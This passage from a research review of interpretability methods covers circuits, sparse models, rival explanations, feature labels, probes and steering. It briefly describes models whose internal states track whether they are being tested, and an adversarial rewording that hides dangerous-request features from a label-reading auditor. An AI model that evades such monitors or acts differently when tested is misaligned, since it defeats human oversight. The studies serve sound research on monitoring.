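Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand and draw a diagram of the groups. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their published diagrams are "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" of what their method found. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams reproduce, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate the prompt is a sum. The estimate that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts applies to its output before this manual simplification, and the published cases come from that quarter.

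A simpler graph can also omit a step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1, which is much easier to read. But the longer graph contained a Denmark feature that the Copenhagen features activated and that reinforced them. If the original model works this way, the shorter graph is unfaithful to it.

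The method leaves out some steps by design. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier word "Sally", but it doesn't show that an attention head looked back at that word because it came after "Aunt". The graph can't show this because it takes the attention patterns as given. In another case, a request for password-stealing software was disguised with scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

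Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with those in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers. A graph is therefore most reliable for neighbouring steps, and a long chain of steps needs to be tested with its own experiments.

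### Splitting up the parameters

A transcoder is a different kind of network from the one it replaces, so it may do the same job by other means. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this by dividing up the network's own parameters. Their method, VPD, writes each table of parameters as a sum of pieces. Each piece responds to a single direction in its input and adds a single direction to its output. Training pushes the pieces towards four requirements:

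- They add up to the original parameters.
- As few as possible matter on any one input.
- Removing the others, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each one is as simple as possible.

The third requirement is much stricter than an ordinary ablation, which removes all the unneeded pieces at once. Suppose one piece raises an answer's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an ordinary ablation would count both as unneeded. Removing only one changes the score by 3, so the third requirement counts both as needed.

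The stricter rule also excludes a lookup table with a separate piece for every training example, because leaving on even a few of the supposedly unneeded pieces interferes with the output. Thousands of pieces have too many combinations to test them all, so during training the method tries some at random and also runs an *adversarial* search for the combinations that disrupt the output most.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 were still in use after training, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of pieces. The last column shows what share of its original training the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

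| Pieces switched on | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| The needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

Models improve very slowly late in training, so a small rise in error can undo the gains from most of the training. By this measure, the explanation that uses 205 pieces per token loses a great deal, even though the text it generates is mostly similar to the original model's.

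The decomposition is also only partly robust to the adversarial search. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 160 steps, the difference was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every search, because a thorough one can add up the tiny effects of thousands of unneeded pieces. They don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which removals someone would realistically want to make.

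The choice of test can change the size of an explanation by a factor of ten. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket. The researchers looked for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts the bracket with all other pieces turned off, and found 14. That set failed completely when they searched for combinations of the other pieces that would break the prediction. For the similar prediction after "< u", a set that had to withstand such a search contained 162 pieces. The set of 14 is a fair description of the main route, but it doesn't show that the other pieces can be ignored.

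When the researchers replaced all four neuron layers, VPD reproduced the model's predictions more accurately than transcoders did for a given sparsity, on three ways of counting sparsity. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer, and the advantage disappeared when the training objectives matched. The transcoders did badly whenever the test differed from their training, while VPD did not. VPD also avoided feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the main figure, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them each time, while the transcoders used nearly every feature they had.

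Because the pieces are real parameters, researchers can edit them. Bushnaq and colleagues picked one that mattered at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They changed its output to make the model continue with "o", which makes a surprised face, and the edit worked. They compared it with LoRA, a standard way of training a small adjustment to a model's parameters. An adjustment trained on 10 examples disturbed the nearby text less than the hand edit but disturbed the rest of the model's behaviour more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, since few tasks have pieces so clearly dedicated to them.

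### Networks trained to be sparse

A different approach is to train a network that is easier to explain from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the parameters to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero. With few connections, a neuron can't easily spread a concept over many others. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

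One circuit determines whether a piece of quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a mark has opened, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, but its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the explanation leaves out 32. The gap is larger for a circuit that determines how to close a list, where the simplified account includes only 4 of 283 connections.

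The list circuit still led to a correct prediction about failures. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full sparse model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Larger sparse models were more capable and had smaller circuits, but the team could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The results also don't rule out that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

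Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made the neurons' activity sparse instead of the parameters. Their five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each layer but lets only 8 be active on any token. It needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model to predict the stories equally well. Its neurons were much easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each neuron, then used the description to guess which texts would activate that neuron. It guessed right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the ordinary model's neurons and 50% by chance. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. Removing those 11 still left 20% of it, so other neurons can partly produce the same prediction. On 15 further prompts, the median circuit had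 12 neurons.

Because the true parts of this model are known, it can also be used to test other methods. Korznikov and colleagues gave a transcoder and an autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. Even with this help, the transcoder's features were noticeably wrong, although its reconstruction error was only 1%. The average similarity between their outputs and those of the real neurons was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. The autoencoder scored 0.47.

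### Whether sparse models explain ordinary ones

Nobody uses these sparse models in practice, so their value depends on how closely they resemble the models people do use. Both kinds of model make the same mistake with long lists, which is some evidence of resemblance. To test this more directly, the OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate between their activations at every layer. They changed the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, then used the bridges to carry the change over to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The team describes both experiments as preliminary.

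Other evidence points to a real difference between sparse and ordinary networks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a large fraction of individual parameters in weight-sparse models, but not in an ordinary model with 70 million parameters. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer to copy one of their sparse layers, each neuron in the ordinary layer mixed about 150 neurons from the sparse one. An explanation of the sparse layer would describe what the ordinary layer computes, but it would do little to explain any single neuron in the ordinary layer.

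### Comparing the remainders

| Method | What it keeps small | What it leaves over | How researchers measure the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Active features per token | Part of the activations, and the steps that produce them | Unexplained variance, and the rise in prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the activations |
| Cross-layer transcoder and attribution graph | Active features per token, then nodes in the graph | Error nodes, pruned nodes and the causes of attention patterns | Next-token agreement, and completeness and replacement scores |
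| Parameter decomposition (VPD) | Pieces that matter per token | Small effects of the other pieces, and how the pieces interact at the neurons | Change in predictions under random and adversarial ablation |
| Weight-sparse network | Nonzero parameters, then connections in a circuit | Connections outside the circuit, and any difference from ordinary models | Performance after ablating everything outside the circuit, and tests through bridges |
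| Activity-sparse network | Active neurons per token | Neurons outside the circuit, and any difference from ordinary models | Probability of the answer with only the circuit, and without it |

Figures from different rows don't measure the same thing. A small share of missing variance can greatly worsen a model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a case in which an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer of GPT-4, and the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computation. Most of the measures are averages over ordinary text, so they can miss rare inputs. The adversarial search is an exception, but it looks for harmful combinations of pieces on inputs that someone has to choose.

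Measuring the unexplained remainder does not reveal whether a part has the wrong label. When an autoencoder absorbs "starts with S" into its feature for "short", the reconstruction loses nothing, but the "starts with S" feature no longer activates on "short", so its label is misleading. Chanin and colleagues found this error by listing words that begin with S and checking which ones failed to activate the feature. They could do this because spelling has known answers, but nobody has such a list for a feature labelled "deception".

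## Several equally simple explanations of one behaviour

Several different explanations can fully reproduce the same behaviour. A preference for simplicity decides between them only if one is simpler than all the others, and often none is. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the evidence can determine its value. For example, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't identify either number. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every alternative.

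### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Most networks have far too many possible explanations to list. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies networks small enough for a nearly complete search. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. It took two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1 with a little noise, and learned *exclusive or*, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1.

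They first ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of these 85, they listed the logical operations that its neurons could be performing, given their activations. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might implement it. They tried two algorithms:

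- Check whether at least one input is 1, and check whether at least one input is 0. Answer 1 if both checks succeed.
- Check whether A is 1 and B is 0, and check whether B is 1 and A is 0. Answer 1 if either check succeeds.

Both algorithms make two checks and then combine them, so neither is simpler by that count. Their intermediate results differ, because when both inputs are 0, one check succeeds in the first algorithm and neither does in the second. Yet the researchers found 159 ways of matching neurons to the checks that scored perfectly on interchange interventions, the test used in causal abstraction, including some for each algorithm.

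Preferring simpler circuits narrows the list of 85 a little. If two circuits differ only by an idle connection, for example, it rules out the larger one. But Méloux and colleagues found that it couldn't reduce the list to one, and they ask why a single extra neuron should be enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, leaving aside networks where the search found none. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. All these networks are tiny compared with a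 language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to language models, but say that someone would have to show why it goes away.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for rival explanations of how GPT-2 small does the indirect object task, where the model must choose "Mary" over "John". They treated the model as about 32,500 connections between its attention heads and neuron layers, and used an automatic search to choose a set of connections and set all the others to zero. The search favoured small sets that gave the right name and whose removal left the model unable to do the task. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first result.

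The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always chose the right name. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appeared in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. On the eight other tasks they tried, the overlap was between 5% and 11%. The two subnetworks for the indirect object task shared 64% of the heads and neuron layers that appeared in either, so they differed mainly in how those parts were connected.

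After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every subnetwork, but those 11 alone produced the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them alone produced it 86.7% of the time. These three form a single path from the input text through the first neuron layer and one late attention head to the output.

A core of three connections is about as simple as an explanation can get, but no single one of them is essential. Removing any one from the full model left it right at least 99.8% of the time, while removing any two cut its accuracy to about 31%. Searches that could not use any of the three found no subnetwork that was right more than 80% of the time on the whole task, so the core is close to essential for that task. But when the researchers separated the sentences by whether the repeated name came first or second, they found good subnetworks for each kind that used none of the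 three.

### Why many subnetworks give the same answer

Suppose six parts of a network add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points to the right answer, and the answer needs 7 points to win. Then 1 and 6 are enough, and so are 2 and 5, or 3 and 4. These three explanations are equally short and have no part in common.

Chen and colleagues generalize this with a counting argument. They assume that each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the output scores. GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁹³⁷ different sets of 1,000 connections. If a researcher tests each set on 100 sentences and can distinguish 1,000 levels of the score on each sentence, there are only 10³⁰⁰ possible results, so an enormous number of sets must give the same result. A further count shows that some of these sets hardly overlap when there are enough of them.

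The argument shows that two sets have the same effect as each other, but the claim that this effect matches the full model's answers comes from the paper's assumptions. The guarantee also fails under stricter tests, because with 1,000 sentences there are 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible results, more than there are sets. An experiment in the same paper, using another search method, suggests that stricter tests allow less variation between circuits. The least similar pair overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

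### Whether the subnetworks show normal operation

Chen and colleagues say that their subnetworks are active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. Their experiments don't establish this, because the search tests each subnetwork with about 96% of the model's connections set to zero, which never happens in ordinary use. The results show that the remaining connections can produce the answer on their own, but not that they do so when the rest of the model is running.

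With the first subnetwork removed, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, about the same as guessing, although it still contained 1,193 of the second subnetwork's 1,289 connections. This is a reason to doubt that the second subnetwork is an independent mechanism in the intact model, since one would expect such a mechanism to keep working. Either the second subnetwork depends on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the damaged model overwhelms its output.

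The path of three connections may also work for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues classed its attention head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of any name it attends to. In the subnetwork, the head receives no information about where to attend. It may lower the score of every name in the text, and lower "John" more because "John" appears twice. That would usually leave "Mary" with the higher score, without any of the steps the intact model uses to find the repeated name.

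### How flexible the mapping may be

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough mapping from activations to variables can match any network to any algorithm. The network has to solve the task, different inputs must always produce different activations, every layer must be able to lead to every possible answer, and the network needs room for the algorithm's variables. It must also be possible in principle to list all the inputs, as it is with texts.

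The proof works because the activations in each layer identify the input. A flexible enough mapping can decode the input from those activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and supply activations that make the network give that answer.

The choice of mapping changes the findings. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of items, mappings restricted to rotations matched the algorithm much worse in the third layer than in earlier layers, which seems to show where the network handles the comparison. Flexible mappings scored almost perfectly in every layer, so this difference disappeared. In a language model with 410 million parameters, a flexible mapping fitted the indirect object task almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. A rotation's score rose roughly as the model learned the task.

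Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as evidence that the model stores the relevant variable along straight directions, but they say they can't justify the step formally. Because the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model, the rotation may have learned part of the task itself. Testing on new inputs exposes some of these false fits. A flexible mapping scored low on names that weren't in its training data.

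Allowing only rotations is therefore a preference for simplicity, and it needs evidence like any other claim about a network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a trained large language model using a variable that it stores non-linearly, but it cites small networks that do this when they learn to repeat sequences.

The restriction doesn't remove every false fit. *Parasite Features* (2026) adds an inert neuron, which affects nothing later in the network. A rotation can still pick out a direction halfway between the inert neuron and a direction that the network really uses. Suppose two inputs differ only in the inert neuron, which is 1 for one input and 0 for the other. Copying activity along the halfway direction from one input to the other moves the working direction by half a unit, so the inert neuron seems to control the output.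 According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm under every matching intervention doesn't settle where in the network each variable is.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Regions of its brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis of the time ran a very large number of tests without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research, in which methods give plausible explanations of networks with random parameters.

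The paper proposes running the same method on many copies of the network with random parameters and counting how many do as well as the real one. If the real network does better than all of 20 random copies, the chance of a random network doing the same is at most 1 in 21, or about 5%.

In one experiment, researchers trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. The classifier did much better than guessing at every layer. But when they repeated this with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights, no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the copies. In the same test for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better. A random network can do well because much of the information is already in the words, and random layers preserve some of it. A layer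 of the trained model may therefore represent sentiment, but the classifier's accuracy is not evidence that training put the information there.

### Too little evidence or too many causes

*The Dead Salmons* paper distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit the same behaviour. The first is *underspecification*, where the evidence is too weak to choose between them, as when many classifiers fit the same few examples. Restricting the kinds of explanation one will accept, for instance by preferring simple ones, can help here. The second is *overdetermination*, where the network has several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Restricting the explanations doesn't help in this case, because all of the mechanisms are present in the network.

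The paper gives a minimal example in which two neurons, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Keeping only A and setting B to zero always gives the right output, and so does keeping only B, so there are two minimal circuits of one neuron each. Exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any measure of simplicity that treats the two neurons alike must give both circuits the same score. Choosing the neuron listed first would break the tie, but the choice would not be based on any difference in how the neurons work.

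### Tests that separate the rivals

In the example of the two copies, a different test leaves only one explanation. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way. The remaining circuit contains both neurons and is the longest of the three that passed the original test. Adding a test never lengthens the list of explanations that pass every test, so dropping inconvenient tests never makes an explanation more identifiable.

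The right test is easy to find in a network of two neurons. In a large model, redundant mechanisms may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which intervention will distinguish them. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation they think a part performs, then predict which quantities later in the network should change when they disturb it and which should not. Two explanations that predict the same final answer may predict different changes in those quantities.

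Comparing a trained model with random copies rules out a different kind of competing explanation. Flexible mappings fit the indirect object task perfectly even in random language models, so a perfect score from such a mapping in a trained model is no evidence that the model uses the algorithm. But the comparison can't help to choose between A and B in the example above, since both neurons contribute to the behaviour.

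When no available test can distinguish between the explanations, *The Dead Salmons* paper recommends reporting all of them. For the two copies, a researcher would report that either neuron is enough and that the evidence fits both. A large network may have too many explanations to list, so the paper suggests repeating the analysis with different random seeds, data and settings, and reporting how much the result varies. If Chen and colleagues had published only their first subnetwork, readers would have had no reason to suspect that another one, with almost entirely different connections, could do the same.

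### What the rivals have in common

Rival circuits may also match when described in less detail. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on a copying task. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", a model should continue with "D". The researchers extracted separate circuits for rare and common tokens in five Pythia models. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. A researcher might have concluded that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

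The evidence was against that. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections that most of the circuits shared gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between rare and common tokens did not affect copying. To check that their tests could detect two mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to copy after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. The tests found both mechanisms. The researchers also found that a circuit could seem up to 85 percentage points more accurate if they kept every connection leaving its parts instead of only those the search had selected.

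The circuits all support one short description, that the model copies whatever followed the earlier occurrence. This description omits which connections do the copying, so it can't be used to predict what will happen when someone cuts one. Sun and Toneva likewise compare networks by the algorithms that fit them, because the match between a network and an algorithm is seldom unique. Hu and colleagues cite a similar result for sparse autoencoders. Individual features often change when researchers train a second autoencoder on the same network, but the groups of directions that the features span stay much the same.

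Whether explanations agree at a higher level still depends on how closely researchers have looked. The copying study compared connections between whole attention heads and neuron layers, but did not test whether those heads and layers process rare and common tokens with different features.

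## What short explanations can be used for

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, people may still be able to use one of them without knowing which is right. How accurate it must be depends on the task. It needs the least accuracy to point a researcher to a part of the network worth studying, and the most to rule out behaviour that nobody has seen.

### Labels for neurons and features

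The shortest explanations in common use are labels of a few words, such as "song titles", for what a neuron or feature responds to. Researchers usually choose a label by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the label can depend on which texts researchers search. The questions from Quora that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. The strongest examples from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described a character taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase.

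Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a neuron's top ten or a random selection, to check that they weren't imagining patterns. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top tens but in only 14% of the random sets. However, they also found one in 82% of the top tens for random directions in the activations. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. BERT represents each collection in its own region and places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another, whether or not the direction stands for anything.

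OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activity from its explanation, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI warned that some neurons may be impossible to describe briefly, and that the explanations ignore what a neuron does to the rest of the network. For example, an explanation that a neuron responds to full stops doesn't show whether it counts sentences or helps predict a capital letter.

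Even the best of these labels did badly in a stricter test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 labels chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons responded to 64% of the words that fitted their labels when those words appeared in sentences. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. The labels also covered only 50% of the text that the neurons responded to.

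The original scores missed such errors because they used only ten texts per neuron, five with strong activity and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. If certain neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", then copying in their activity from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. In most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words.

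Vague wording is part of the problem. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", and a label such as "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" doesn't make clear whether the neuron responds to 1995. Such a label is short partly because it omits details that the reader has to fill in. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

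### Automatic labels in 2026

Researchers now often label the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, and some have fixed the sampling problem. The method in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a language model documents from several levels of a feature's activity, including none, and asks for a description of at most 20 words. The model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity level on 50 other documents. But scoring one feature at a time can't detect absorption, as *DECODE* (2026) points out. For example, a "starts with S" feature looks correct on its own even if a different feature is active in its place on "short".

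In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so the script can change while the words stay the same. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described the content. The next table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

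| Version of the sentence | Missed in layer 16 | Missed in layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Serbian, Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier except when the sentence was in Cyrillic. The labels were largely accurate for the texts that activated the features most, so readers can't tell from a label that such a gap exists. A feature labelled "deception" might detect deception only in English. Karne notes that a more general feature may take over when the expected one is inactive. In that case the model hasn't lost the information, but the label is still misleading.

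Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* (2026) replace the list of labelled features with free text. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), one language model describes an activation in English and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which encourages descriptions that identify the activation, whether or not they are true.

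In the evidence so far, short descriptions of a model's activations can identify the activations they describe, but they also contain errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment in which such descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple classifiers were better at sorting the same activations into categories. The descriptions also contain verifiably false claims about the text the model is reading, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. Some of the descriptions have independent support. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that they changed as expected when researchers made prompts more realistic, or steered a model towards or away from recognizing a test. Some internal state therefore tracks whether the model is in a test, but this doesn't confirm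 everything else in the descriptions.

Labels and descriptions of this quality are good enough to suggest what to investigate. Anyone who relies on one for more than that has to test it on text that wasn't used to produce it, including similar text that the label should exclude.

### Detecting and changing behaviour

A detector can work even if its label is wrong, as long as its signal is reliable. The standard simple detector is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. A probe that reads only a few autoencoder features has fewer weights to fit, so one might expect it to do better when examples are scarce or misleading.

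*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe under difficult conditions and found that the autoencoder's features did not consistently do better (see also *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*). The features seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out other uses.

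Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the training data. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoder features and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The probes may have succeeded because a linear probe can use the whole activation for one purpose, whereas an autoencoder discards part of the activation and learns its features without reference to any particular detection task. The choice of comparison also affects the result. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found that some studies favouring autoencoders had compared their features with probes that read only the last token. The autoencoders'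 apparent advantage shrank when researchers let the probes combine information from all the tokens.

*Steering* means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. In *AxBench* (2025), a model had to follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer. Simple methods, including asking for the concept in the prompt, did better than autoencoder features. A 2026 benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues review tested how well methods control the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. One simple method separately averages the activations for texts with and without the desired property, then adds the difference to the model's activations. It scored 84.5 with a difference calculated from the activations themselves and 42.3 with one calculated from autoencoder features. The two versions acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

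Later work has partly revised the steering results. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and label the features, and the autoencoder then came close to a trained LoRA adjustment at steering. Some of the earlier failure therefore came from not finding the right feature. But this method loses one advantage of autoencoders, that they can find features without labelled examples.

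Steering results also depend on details of the experiment. In a sentiment task on Gemma 2 2B, one intervention improved performance by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another. The way researchers edit a feature matters too. If they replace the activation with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction, they also delete everything the autoencoder missed. They can avoid this by adding only the change,

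x′ = x + (z′ − z)d,

where x is the activation, d is the feature's direction, and z and z′ are its old and new strengths. Raising a feature from 2 to 5 then adds 3d and leaves the unexplained remainder in place.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe when the target is known, and with a direction taken straight from the activations when the aim is to steer the model. Autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because a probe can find only what someone has already thought of and collected examples of. Even a rough label can help a researcher notice something unexpected, which a probe can then check.

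### Stability under rewording

An auditor might read the labels of a model's most active features and block a request if the labels suggest danger. This works only if the features stay mostly the same when someone rewords the request. Ladner and Althoff tested this in five model families by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a change. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If 13 of the 20 features stay, the overlap is 13/27, or about 0.48.

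| Model and method | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
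| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The figures are averages over layers, and in GPT-2's worst layer the overlap after a full rephrasing was only 0.05, or about two features out of 20. These overlaps are estimates of the worst case, not the results of typical rewordings. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff calculated the activations for several rewordings, drew a box around them and searched the box for the point that changed the top 20 most. Some points in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, but the search may also have missed a worse one.

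In their main example, the sentence asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" concerned biology. The researchers defined a box using changes as small as replacing "someone" with "somebody", then searched it for a point that would suppress those four features. All four dropped out of the top eight, so an auditor reading the labels would have missed the warning.

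Karne's measurements on Gemma 3 27B are closer to ordinary use because Karne compared real sentences and did not search for the worst case. The features active at the end of an English sentence and at the end of its paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.63, so about three-quarters of the features in each set were also in the other. The average overlap for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one was 0.13.

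Some change in the features is expected when a text is reworded, because an accurate account of the model should change when the model's computation does. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next word 21% of the time. An autoencoder that produced the same features for every input would have a perfect overlap of 1, but its features would explain nothing about the model.

Ladner and Althoff therefore tried to make the replacement model more accurate on reworded inputs. Their *verification-aware training* penalizes errors anywhere in the box around a sentence's activations, instead of only at the original activation. In layer 6 of GPT-2, it reduced the guaranteed limit on the autoencoder's error by about 90%. On the original sentences, the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, and reconstruction became slightly worse. But they could prove that a feature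 would stay in the top 20 throughout the box for only two or three of the 20. They attribute much of the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself. The training made the autoencoder match the model better, but made the labels an auditor would read only slightly more stable.

### Assurance about rare behaviour

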